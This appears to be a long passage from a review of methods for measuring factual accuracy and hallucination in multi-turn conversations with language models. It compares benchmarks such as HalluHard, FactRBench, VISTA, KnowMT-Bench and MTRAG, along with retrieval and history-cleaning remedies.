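GPT-6 Astra is behind GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5 before the length adjustment and first after it. The models are so close that the choice of length penalty decides their order. Chen and colleagues report tokens per correct fact separately, but they don't adjust F1 in this way. A similar correction could help show how much of the drop in KnowMT-Bench comes from longer answers.

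OpenAI now considers HealthBench almost at the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional, in which clinicians ask the questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that this version has 525 cases, each with one or more turns. Physicians again wrote criteria for each case. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 64.7.

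### Scoring without the conversation

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating medical models, found that a widely used testing program for HealthBench Professional passed on only the user's last message. This made no difference to the 78% of cases with a single user message. In the other 115 cases, the system might get only a request such as "give me a table", with no indication of the subject, while the grader still required an answer about the right disease.

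The overall score rose when the full conversation was restored, and all of the gain came from those 115 cases. For these questions, the history clearly helped more than it interfered. The comparison can't measure the interference, because a model that isn't told the subject of a question has almost no chance of answering it well. Since including the history can change the score, two published scores may not be comparable if one team gave the model the whole conversation and the other didn't.

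Scoring every reply would avoid relying on the last one, but people may find individual replies harder to judge. For *DistressBench*, clinicians labelled the same conversations both ways. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was fairly good on the criteria for the last reply (0.64) but hardly better than chance on the labels for each turn (about 0.03). The researchers withdrew their analysis of how quality changed from turn to turn. They also tried giving credit for anything the model had said earlier. Scores rose by different amounts for different models, so a model's rank depended partly on whether it had to repeat earlier points in its last answer to get credit for them.

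## Checking open-ended answers claim by claim

Gold answers, must-have facts and HealthBench's criteria all require people to decide in advance what a reply should contain. Testers can avoid this work by splitting a reply into claims and looking for evidence for each one. They can then check any reply in a conversation, including one to an unplanned question, and catch false claims about things no gold answer mentions, but omissions are harder to notice.

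### From Wikipedia to web search

FActScore popularized this approach in 2023 by checking statements in short biographies against Wikipedia. LongFact followed in 2024 with 2,280 prompts on many topics and an automatic checker called SAFE. For each claim, SAFE has a language model write a search query, read the results and write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

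Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE's search tool returns only short extracts from web pages. The checker may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an extract happens to resemble it.

LongFact has also become too easy. Fan and colleagues report an error rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on it, even without web search, and note that its topics tend to be well documented online. With so few errors, the test is unlikely to show whether a change, such as adding a conversation, makes a model less accurate.

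Errors can also arise before any search, when the checker splits the answer into claims. For *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by two models. About 13% of the claims were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. One answer said that the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the drop without the condition, so the claim read as a forecast.

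Liu and colleagues' own checker, VeriFact, adds a repair step. Three language models flag claims that lack context, as well as links between sentences that were lost when the answer was split into claims. A model then rewrites or adds claims. On answers chosen for having many such problems, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's. GPT-4o judged which claims were incomplete and was also one of the three models in the repair step, which could favour VeriFact. But VeriFact's figure rose only to 26.3% when the other two models did the flagging alone.

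When people added missing context to the claims by hand, about a quarter of the claims they changed got a different verdict. Many that had looked supported no longer did, so checkers that lose context probably make models look more accurate than they are.

### Adding recall

If a test checks only the claims in an answer, a model can score well by saying little. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked why English is not the official language of the United States, and Llama-3.1-70B replied only that the country had no official language at the federal level. Every claim was correct, so precision was 100%, but the reply didn't answer the question.

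LongFact's developers dealt with this by setting a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as a full answer. With $s$ for the number of supported claims in a reply, recall is

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{s}{K},\, 1\right)$$

The same $K$ applies to every question, whether it needs two facts or fifty, and any true claim counts towards it, including trivia.

Liu and colleagues' test, FactRBench, instead has a list of reference facts for each question. Its 1,096 questions come from real chats with language models (649) and from moderated Reddit forums on subjects such as science and history (447). For the Reddit questions, the reference facts come from popular human answers. For the chat questions, four language models wrote answers, and Liu and colleagues kept the claims that web evidence supported. FactRBench measures precision against web pages and recall against the reference facts.

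| Model | Precision, all questions | Recall, chat questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-123B | 82.2 | 67.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 | 54.3 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o's precision on FactRBench is 83%, whereas the gold answers in KnowMT-Bench supported only 32% of GPT-4o's statements. The questions are different, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, because FactRBench counts a true claim as correct even if it isn't on the reference list.

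The recall figures are less reliable. GPT-4o was one of the four models that supplied reference facts for the chat questions, and Liu and colleagues warn that this may inflate its score. The Reddit results suggest that it does, since GPT-4o leads Mistral-123B by ten points on the chat questions but is level with it on the Reddit ones, where people wrote the reference answers.

Liu and colleagues think recall is so low on the Reddit questions because people's answers are more diverse. The number of reference facts may matter just as much. They report about 2.8 human answers per question and 64 reference facts per answer, or about 180 facts per question if none overlap. The model answers in their test of fact extraction contained about 32 claims on average. An answer of that length could cover at most 18% of 180 facts if each claim matched one fact, and the best model scored 17.5%. KnowMT-Bench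 has only 5.6 must-have facts per question, so its recall comes much closer to measuring whether an answer is adequate.

### Conversations with required citations

FactRBench has no earlier turns, but HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, checks claims in conversations. It has 250 opening questions each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A typical legal question is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault said, the night before, that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published by 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and the other half have 5 to 30.

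The simulated user asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every user message includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

The judge first uses a language model to extract the claims that have a citation. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence. It opens some of the pages and PDFs it finds, selects the most relevant passages (up to about 1,500 words) and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. The reference fails if the source doesn't exist or the citation details are wrong, and the content fails if the source doesn't fully support the claim.

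Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind of failure with a claim about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The claim cites the correct paper but wrongly describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A checker that only confirmed that the paper exists would miss this error.

A claim counts as a hallucination if either verdict is negative, and the hallucination rate is

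$$H = \frac{\text{claims with a wrong reference or unsupported content}}{\text{claims that the judge could check}}$$

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three fields and sampled five claims per reply. With three replies per conversation, that gave at most 1,500 claims per field. Code seldom comes with citations, so for code they used all 200 conversations and measured the share of replies with at least one invented package, faulty installation command or nonexistent function.

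| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The average combines shares of claims with shares of replies, so the separate columns are more informative. Web search greatly reduced the rates in research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in programming. All the models came out between August and December 2025, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

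Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. Thinking before answering helped GPT-5.2, whose average without it was 58.8%, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2. More thinking didn't reliably lower the rate further. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at the low thinking setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

Some of these ups and downs may be noise. GLM-4.7's rate in law ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% across three levels of randomness in word choice, with no consistent trend, while its average over the four fields varied by only 0.4 points. A difference of a few points in one field is therefore weak evidence.

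### What counts as a hallucination

GPT-5 with thinking has an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, while the GPT-5 family has rates as low as about 1% on LongFact. SAFE accepts a claim if any search result supports it, whereas HalluHard requires the source the model cited to support the whole claim. A true claim with the wrong page number therefore fails on HalluHard, so the 64.8% rate doesn't mean that most of what the model writes is false. HalluHard's questions are also harder, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to its stricter definition.

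The two verdicts divide failed claims into those with a wrong reference and those with a correct reference that doesn't support the claim. Subtracting the share of claims with a wrong reference from $H$ gives the share of the second kind. The table shows the results for the research questions.

| Model | All failures | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 75.3 | 28.1 | 47.2 |
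| The same, with web search | 52.6 | 6.4 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| The same, with web search | 29.6 | 7.0 | 22.6 |

With web search, both models cited far fewer wrong references. But GPT-5.2 misdescribed real sources as often as before, in nearly half of its claims, while Opus 4.5 did so half as often. Fan and colleagues observed that Claude cites more encyclopaedic sources and GPT more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. Opus 4.5 may have done better partly because it cited more sources it could open.

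HalluHard's extractor skips claims that don't cite a source, so false claims without citations aren't counted. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims per reply keeps models from gaining an advantage by writing less. This gives short and long replies equal weight, but a reply with five safe claims would still have a lower error rate than a thorough one with three errors in twenty claims. HalluHard doesn't measure recall, so it can't show what the cautious reply omitted.

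### Agreement with people

Two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. They agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. It matched them on 97.0% of the reference verdicts. Because there were so few claims, its lead over SAFE comes from about seven verdicts.

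When most claims fail, high agreement with people is also weaker evidence that the judge is accurate. On the research questions, 13 of the 15 model configurations without web search had a hallucination rate above 80%. If the ten replies were typical, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with people nearly as often. Cohen's kappa would measure how far the judge's agreement with people exceeds chance.

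In a further check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's legal verdicts and agreed with 86% of the verdicts on content. In both fields, many disagreements were about how strict to be. The judge rejected a claim about a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the model had added sample questions for teachers that were not in the book. Another checker accepted the same claim as a fair paraphrase with examples. The judge also rejected a real physics article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

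### Do later turns cause more errors?

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. As evidence, Fan's team counted how many wrong references from the first reply recurred later in conversations about research. Across the seven models they examined, 137 of 1,860 did (about 7%), with rates from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without thinking.

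Direct repetition probably explains only a small part of the later errors. Up to 1,000 of each model's sampled claims come from the second and third turns. If each repeated reference accounts for one failed claim, repetition raises the failure rate in those turns by about one percentage point for Opus 4.5 and about three for GPT-5.2. This estimate is rough because a model may use the same reference for several claims.

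Some references might have recurred even without the conversation history. A follow-up question is usually about the same subject, and a model that misremembers a paper may cite it wrongly again in a fresh conversation. It would help to know how often correct references recur, because if they recur as often as incorrect ones, the repetition may only reflect that the subject stayed the same.

There is also a more basic problem with comparing turns, because each turn asks a different question. Write $e(q, H)$ for the error rate on question $q$ after history $H$, with $\varnothing$ for no history. The change from the first turn to the third is then

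$$e(q_3, H_3) - e(q_1, \varnothing) = \underbrace{[e(q_3, H_3) - e(q_3, \varnothing)]}_{\text{effect of the history}} + \underbrace{[e(q_3, \varnothing) - e(q_1, \varnothing)]}_{\text{difference between the questions}}$$

HalluHard measures only the total. In law, research and medicine, the second bracket is probably positive, because later questions are likely harder. In legal conversations, the simulated user has instructions to ask a specific follow-up. After the question about the mechanic, a law student might ask how courts in one particular state have ruled on such statements. Far fewer documents cover that than the general rule, so a model is more likely to get it wrong, even in a new conversation.

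Another experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations and papers that don't exist. The models were more likely to decline when the paper was invented and to give a wrong answer when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough about obscure papers for a model to guess, but not enough for it to answer correctly. A conversation that moves from textbook material to obscure details would therefore produce more errors even if the model couldn't see the earlier turns.

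For programming, Fan and colleagues do explain the trend by the questions. These conversations start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives a model less room to invent things. The scoring probably adds to the effect. If each function call in a reply has a probability $p$ of being invented, independently of the others, a reply with $k$ calls has at least one invented call with probability

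$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.03$, that is 46% for a reply with 20 calls and 14% for one with 5. The rate would fall as replies got shorter, even if the model were no more accurate.

If changes in the questions can lower the rate in programming, they can also raise it in other fields, so the rising rates don't establish that the conversation history causes errors. KnowMT-Bench avoids this problem by asking the same question with and without a preceding conversation, and it found a small increase in contradicted facts.

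HalluHard could include a similar comparison. The testers would rewrite the third question in each conversation so that it made sense alone, ask the same model in a new conversation, and have the same judge check the citations. The difference between the two rates would estimate the first bracket. The rewriting would need care, because a question like "Does that exception apply to phone calls?" becomes easier or harder depending on how much of the earlier conversation it includes.

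### Checking each turn against the dialogue

Claim checkers can also use the conversation as evidence. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that goes through a conversation turn by turn and keeps a list of what the model has already established. When extracting claims from each reply, the checker, also called VISTA, uses the earlier turns to work out what words like "it" refer to. It also extracts assumptions, so "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew.

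VISTA then compares each claim with a reference text for that turn and with the list of background knowledge. Claims that neither supports fall into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (opinions and personal experiences) and abstentions, where the model expresses uncertainty or declines to answer. If $V_t$ is the set of verified claims in turn $t$ and $O_t$ the set of out-of-scope claims, the background knowledge $B$ for the next turn is

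$$B_{t+1} = B_t \cup V_t \cup O_t$$

This could help with last answers that refer back to the conversation, such as the one beginning "For the third option", which KnowMT-Bench's scorer may be unable to interpret. But the list can also spread errors, because if the checker accepts a false claim in the first turn, that claim becomes evidence for later ones.

Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on four collections of dialogues in which people had labelled replies as supported or unsupported. They compared it with a version of FActScore and with asking a language model directly for a verdict on the reply. The table shows how often each method matched the human labels when the checking was done by GPT-5 and by Mistral-7B, a small open model.

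| Dataset | GPT-5: VISTA | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: direct verdict | Mistral-7B: VISTA | Mistral-7B: FActScore | Mistral-7B: direct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| BEGIN | 87.2 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| FaithDial | 79.5 | 67.0 | 64.7 | 72.0 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| FADE | 63.4 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 66.0 | 45.9 | 41.6 |

VISTA was the most accurate method in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight models and four datasets. The gains were especially large for small models, probably because each step is easier than giving a single overall verdict. On AIS, however, even GPT-5 with VISTA matched only 60% of the labels, and its lead over the other methods was not statistically significant.

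The labels are part of the problem. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 turns claim by claim and disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of them. In most of these cases, the original annotators had accepted a reply in which the students found an unsupported claim or an opinion. A checker that always agreed with the students would have scored only about 74% against the original labels on the 227 turns.

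The results provide less evidence about VISTA's most distinctive feature, detecting when a reply conflicts with the source or an earlier turn. The students labelled only 8 of the 888 claims as contradictions, even though Lewis and colleagues had deliberately included 20 conversations in which VISTA, using a DeepSeek model, had reported one. The students therefore confirmed no contradiction in at least 12 of these conversations. AIS and BEGIN also label only the last reply in each conversation, and the replies in BEGIN and FADE come from models such as GPT-2, which is far weaker than current ones. Newer models' contradictions may be fewer and harder to spot.

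### One conversation, four methods

The methods differ most in which mistakes they miss. Suppose a model invents a £10 handling fee for taxing a vehicle in its second reply, then repeats the fee in its last answer, which also omits the MOT certificate. The table shows what each method would probably record.

| Mistake | KnowMT-Bench | FactRBench's method | HalluHard's method | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
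| Invented fee in the second reply | not checked | not checked | a failure, if the model cites a source for it | lacking evidence |
| Same fee in the last answer | neutral | not supported | a failure, if the model cites a source for it | lacking evidence, unless the checker accepted the fee earlier |
| Missing MOT certificate | missing fact | missing fact, if it is on the list | not noticed | not noticed |

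None of the three methods that check claims against sources includes a comparison of the same question asked alone and in a conversation. KnowMT-Bench has that comparison but doesn't check whether neutral statements are true, and these account for most of the fall in F1. Adding source checks to KnowMT-Bench would be fairly cheap. The web searches for HalluHard's judge cost about $0.11 for ten replies with around 120 claims. At that price, the searches for a model's 801 last answers, with and without the conversation, would cost less than $20, plus the cost of running the judge. Answers in KnowMT-Bench don't cite sources, so the judge would have to search for each claim from its wording, as SAFE does.

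If the share of false claims among the neutral statements were the same in both conditions, the fall in F1 would mostly be due to longer answers. If the share were higher after a conversation, the model would be making additional factual errors that the gold answers don't cover.

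## Retrieval and cleaning of the history as remedies

Another way to find out why last answers get worse is to try to repair them. Write $D$ for documents returned by a search, $c(H)$ for a cleaned version of the history and $M'$ for a model with extra training. The ordinary last answer is $M(H, q)$, and the three main remedies replace it with

$$M(H, D, q), \qquad M(c(H), q), \qquad M'(H, q)$$

Retrieval leaves the history in place but gives the model a better source than its memory. If the drop in accuracy then disappears, the history mainly harms answers from memory. Cleaning removes or shortens the earlier text, which should reduce contradictions if errors in that text are the cause. Extra training leaves the input unchanged and shows whether the history affects a model less when it has learned more about the subject. Chen and colleagues tried all three on Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion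 parameters.

### Searching the benchmark's own sources

For retrieval, they used Qwen-2.5-7B and four strategies, which differ in when the system searches and what it searches for.

| Condition | Factual F1 | Contradiction score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question by itself, no search | 19.9 | 3.5 | 367 |
| Question by itself, with search | 40.8 | 1.9 | 194 |
| Conversation, no search | 17.7 | 3.8 | 544 |
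| Search before the last answer, using the last question | 40.2 | 2.3 | 305 |
| Search before the last answer, using the whole conversation | 39.7 | 2.6 | 252 |
| Search at every turn, using the current question | 41.0 | 2.0 | 231 |
| Search at every turn, using the conversation so far | 37.8 | 2.4 | 265 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval can reverse the drop, because searching at every turn gave a higher F1 than asking the question by itself with a search. The 0.2-point difference comes from the best of four strategies on one small model, and they report no significance test for it. Asking the question by itself still did better on the other two measures.

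In the fourth row of the table, the model wrote its earlier replies from memory, with whatever errors that involved, and got documents only for the last question. F1 was 0.6 points lower than for the question by itself, compared with 2.2 points lower without retrieval. So the ordinary errors in the history did little harm to F1 once the model had documents to answer from. The answers were still much wordier after a conversation, at 305 tokens per correct fact compared with 194 for the question by itself.

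Searching at the earlier turns as well added 0.8 points of F1 and cut the tokens per correct fact from 305 to 231. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the documents retrieved at each step, which they say keep errors from accumulating. That may be part of the reason, but the model may also have imitated a more concise history.

The doubling of F1 is weak evidence of how much retrieval usually helps, because the search pool consisted of the reference documents for the benchmark's own questions. The system split these documents into chunks of 512 tokens, picked 15 candidates and gave the model the best five, with instructions to answer strictly from them. Every question therefore had a suitable source in the pool, often the same page the gold answer came from. An answer that follows this page will contain fewer statements that the gold answer doesn't mention. On the open web, the system would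 also have to handle outdated and unreliable pages.

The pool was the same with and without a conversation, but a conversation involves a search at every turn, and so more chances to find the right page. The model's earlier replies could then already contain part of the gold answer. This advantage could easily be worth 0.2 points.

Using the whole conversation as the query made the results worse, especially when retrieval was run at every turn. This is unsurprising for self-contained questions, since the last question is enough to search with and the rest of the conversation shifts the search towards other subjects.

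### Selecting, summarizing and revising

Chen and colleagues tested ways of cleaning the history on Qwen2.5-32B. In one, the model first selects the relevant parts of the conversation, and in another it summarizes the conversation. In both, it then answers the last question from the shortened version. They compared these with two remedies that leave the history unchanged. One adds an instruction that the model may consult the conversation but should rely mainly on its own knowledge. The other, Self-Refine, has the model criticize and revise its own answer.

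| Condition | Factual F1 | Contradiction score | Tokens per correct fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question by itself | 22.9 | 2.8 | 365 |
| Conversation, untreated | 22.1 | 3.1 | 434 |
| Instruction | 21.9 | 3.1 | 417 |
| Summary | 24.1 | 3.3 | 259 |
| Selection | 24.1 | 3.2 | 319 |
| Self-revision | 19.8 | 2.9 | 525 |

Selecting from the history and summarizing it both raised F1 above the score for the question alone. Chen and colleagues rank selection first and argue that removing noise works better than compressing it, but the two F1 scores differ by only 0.05 points, and summarizing produced more concise answers. There was little to repair, since this model's drop of 0.9 points was not statistically significant.

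Contradictions rose slightly with both methods. If cleaning had worked by removing false statements, contradictions should have fallen, as they did in the finance experiment with evidence-backed replies. Answer length changed the most. With a summary, the model needed 40% fewer tokens per correct fact than in the untreated conversation, and also fewer than when it was given only the question. Much of the gain in F1 could therefore come from leaving out extra material.

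This doesn't rule out the errors in the history as a cause, because the model did the cleaning itself. In the vehicle-tax conversation, for example, a filter for relevance would keep the false statement that UK drivers no longer need insurance, because it is relevant to the last question. A filter for accuracy would need an outside source.

The chat format may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern of higher F1, shorter answers and slightly more contradictions when they pasted the unedited conversation into a single message. If the cleaned history also went into the same message as the question, that may explain some of the improvement. Comparing the cleaned history with the full history in the same position would separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of the format.

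Self-revision had the opposite effect. It reduced contradictions to 2.9% but lowered F1 by more than two points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. The answers also became longer relative to the facts they covered, so the model apparently didn't just delete doubtful claims. The plain instruction made almost no difference. Models may be unable to ignore the history on request, or the history may mostly affect style, which the instruction didn't mention.

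### Extra training in medicine and finance

HuatuoGPT (medicine) and Fin-R1 (finance), which other researchers built from Qwen-2.5-7B, show the effect of extra training in a subject. The first number in each cell is for the question asked alone, and the second is for the question asked at the end of a conversation.

| Questions | Model | Factual F1 | Contradiction score | Tokens per correct fact |
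|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen-2.5-7B | 29.6 → 27.4 | 1.4 → 2.2 | 261 → 368 |
| Medicine | HuatuoGPT | 34.5 → 33.9 | 2.3 → 1.4 | 163 → 143 |
| Not medicine | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.6 → 14.4 | 4.2 → 4.4 | 403 → 603 |
| Not medicine | HuatuoGPT | 18.0 → 18.1 | 5.6 → 5.5 | 267 → 227 |
| Finance | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.5 → 14.6 | 2.3 → 2.1 | 376 → 578 |
| Finance | Fin-R1 | 14.5 → 13.4 | 2.2 → 3.5 | 568 → 512 |

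HuatuoGPT had a higher F1 than the original model, and its score hardly fell after a conversation. Medical knowledge can't fully explain this, because the model's F1 didn't fall on legal and financial questions either. Unlike most models in the benchmark, it also became more concise after a conversation. The training may have changed its writing style as well as its knowledge, and concise answers tend to get a higher F1.

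Fin-R1 did worse than the original model on the subject it was trained on. Its score dropped slightly less, by 1.1 points against 1.9, but it started lower and contradicted the gold answers more after a conversation.

The token limit makes the results for HuatuoGPT and Fin-R1 harder to interpret. Both models write out their reasoning before answering, as QwQ-32B does. QwQ-32B also seemed to become more concise after a conversation, but this effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues doubled its token limit. They report no such check for the other two models.

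### When the search query depends on the conversation

Searching with the last question works well in KnowMT-Bench because the question is complete. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) tests conversations in which the last question may be incomplete. In one of its examples, a user asks who runs Apple and then types "its address?". Those two words are too vague for a useful search, so the system first has to turn them into something like "What is the address of Apple Inc?". This step is called query rewriting.

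MTRAG has 110 conversations averaging 7.7 turns, drawing on Wikipedia pages, financial forum posts, US government sites and technical documentation. Annotators talked to a working retrieval system. At each turn, they corrected the set of passages it had found and edited its reply until it was accurate and complete. Each conversation took 30 to 60 minutes. Each of the 842 turns became a test item with a reference answer, and the tested model receives the corrected earlier turns as a fixed history. Annotators repaired 92% of the replies, so MTRAG provides little evidence of how models cope with their own mistakes.

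Katsis and colleagues compared several search queries. As in KnowMT-Bench, searching with the full conversation did poorly, and it often returned the same passages repeatedly. The last message alone worked better, and a rewritten version of it worked best. With Elser, the strongest of the three search methods, rewriting raised recall, the share of the relevant passages that appear in the top five results, from 0.49 to 0.52. Recall depended heavily on the turn, even with rewritten queries.

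| Questions | Number | Share of relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|
| First turn | 102 | 0.89 |
| Later turns, all | 675 | 0.47 |
| Later turns, self-contained | 555 | 0.48 |
| Later turns, context-dependent | 120 | 0.42 |

Unclear references explain little of this drop, because recall was almost as low for later questions that were self-contained. A more likely cause is the way the questions were created. The opening questions came from existing question sets or from documents the researchers had chosen in advance, so a matching passage was easy to find. For later turns, annotators were told to move on to different passages. They could try any search terms they liked, including words from the answer, so they could find passages that a single automatic query would probably miss.

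The same problem affects the results for answers. Nearly all of the nine models answered first questions better than later ones, even when given the correct passages. Katsis and colleagues take this as proof that answering is harder in a conversation, but as with HalluHard, the later questions may have been harder in themselves.

Another of their comparisons is more useful for judging retrieval as a remedy. They gave the models only the correct passages, then those passages plus enough other search results to make five, and finally the top five results of an ordinary search. GPT-4o's overlap with the reference material was 0.46, 0.40 and 0.38, and a panel of model judges gave it 0.73, 0.68 and 0.66. Most of its loss came from adding the other passages, while all the correct ones were still present. For Llama 3.1 405B, by the judges' scores, more of the loss came in the last step. Retrieved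 text can evidently distract a model much as an irrelevant turn does.

*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), the successor to MTRAG, is closer to a last-turn test. It has 666 conversations and scores the reply to one question from each. Nearly half of the answerable questions depend on the context, compared with about 18% in MTRAG. Rewriting the query raised Elser's recall from 0.39 to 0.52 on the context-dependent questions. It also raised recall on self-contained questions, from 0.40 to 0.46, perhaps because rewriting adds names or terms from earlier turns.

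All 13 models gave worse replies with search results than with the correct passages. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of them, fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on the judges' score. Models also did worse when the user questioned or disputed the previous reply than when the user asked a follow-up. They consistently did badly on ambiguous questions, where they tended to guess what the user meant and answer instead of asking.

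MTRAG was also the basis of a public competition in 2026. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the entry that came second of 38 in the search task. It used query rewriting and a language model to reorder the results, and scored 0.55 on a measure where 1 means a perfect ranking. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes the entry that won the task of answering from supplied passages. It had seven models write candidate answers and GPT-4o-mini choose among them, and scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best baseline. The first score shows that finding the right passages remains difficult even for specialized systems, though neither score measures the harm done by a conversation.

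### Retrieval when the question comes in pieces

MTRAG has no single-turn version of its later questions. Handa and Azad have single-turn versions of theirs because they sharded 750 complete questions, each requiring several facts. They ran each question five times per condition, with seven search methods and without search. One question is about when the *Real Housewives* series began in the largest city of the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. In the sharded version, the user first says only that they want to know when a certain series started. In later messages, the user names the show, says that the series is set in the largest city of a state, and finally identifies the state through the station.

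In one conversation, the system searched with each message as it came. The first message was so vague that the results included a Chinese film and a Taiwanese temple. After the second message, Llama-3.3-70B gave the start date of the New York series. It got to Georgia, Atlanta and the right date only after the last message.

Retrieval greatly improved the answers in every condition, but the drop remained. F1 in this study measures the word overlap between a short answer and the reference, so its values can't be compared with factual F1.

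| Condition | Complete question | In pieces | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 23.0 | 19.0 | 17% |
| Search with all the user's messages so far | 43.6 | 38.5 | 12% |
| Search with the latest message only | 43.6 | 36.5 | 16% |

With retrieval, the loss was smaller as a share of the score but larger in points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest model, lost 5.4 points when the search used all the user's messages, while Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7. Scoring with a model judge that accepted different wordings gave nearly the same average drop on three of the models, so scoring by word overlap doesn't explain the drop. Handa and Azad also gave each conversation the score of its best answer attempt, which favours conversations, so a test of the last answer alone might have shown a larger drop.

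To find what caused the loss, they also sent all the pieces as a list in one message, as Laban and colleagues had done. The table shows how many points five of the search methods lost from the rewording and how many from spreading the pieces over turns. A negative number is a gain.

| Search method | Rewording | Spreading over turns | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
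| Dense (compares meanings) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG2 (graph of facts) | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG (graph, extracts names first) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| ToG-2 (graph, extracts names first) | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

For the first three methods, the whole loss came from rewording the question as a list of conversational clues, before there was any conversation. BM25 lost the most because it depends on the exact words of the query. Spreading the clues over several turns helped it, since each turn ran a new search, which gave another chance to find the evidence. Methods that first extract names from the query were much less affected by the rewording. HippoRAG lost more from the conversation itself.

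Finding the evidence was often not enough. In about a quarter of the paired runs, the system found every supporting passage both for the complete question and during the conversation, but the score was still 11.6 points lower in the conversation. Handa and Azad conclude that models fail to combine evidence from different turns.

Part of the reason may be that, in their setup, the model receives the conversation and the passages from the current search, but not the passages from earlier searches. The content of a passage found at the second turn is therefore missing from the input at the fourth unless the model repeated it in a reply. This probably explains only part of the drop when the query contains all the user's messages, because the final search alone then found 51% of the supporting passages on average, almost as many as all the searches together (56%). When the query was only the latest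 message, the figures were 43% and 61%, so much more of the evidence was missing from the input by the end.

These results seem to conflict with KnowMT-Bench, where retrieval almost removed the drop in F1. The main difference is that KnowMT-Bench ends with the complete question, so the search can use it directly, with no loss from rewording. That also explains why searching with earlier messages helped six of the seven methods here, while in KnowMT-Bench the whole conversation made a worse query than the last question.

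Handa and Azad tested a case close to the missing one. They added a final message that restated all the pieces, and searched with that message. With HippoRAG, ToG-2 and LightRAG, which all extract key terms first, three models recovered 92% to 123% of the loss. With the other four methods they recovered 7% to 39%, because the restatement kept the wording that those methods handle badly. The extra message also gave the models another attempt at the answer, which may have inflated the recovery. Still, the earlier turns did little lasting harm when the last message was complete and the search method worked with its wording, as KnowMT-Bench also found.

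The results also became much less predictable, as in the sharded conversations of Laban and colleagues. With retrieval and queries built from all the user's messages, scores fell by only 1.9 points in the best runs when the question came in pieces, but by 8.2 in the worst. KnowMT-Bench has only one run per conversation, so it can't show whether searching at every turn also makes answers more consistent.
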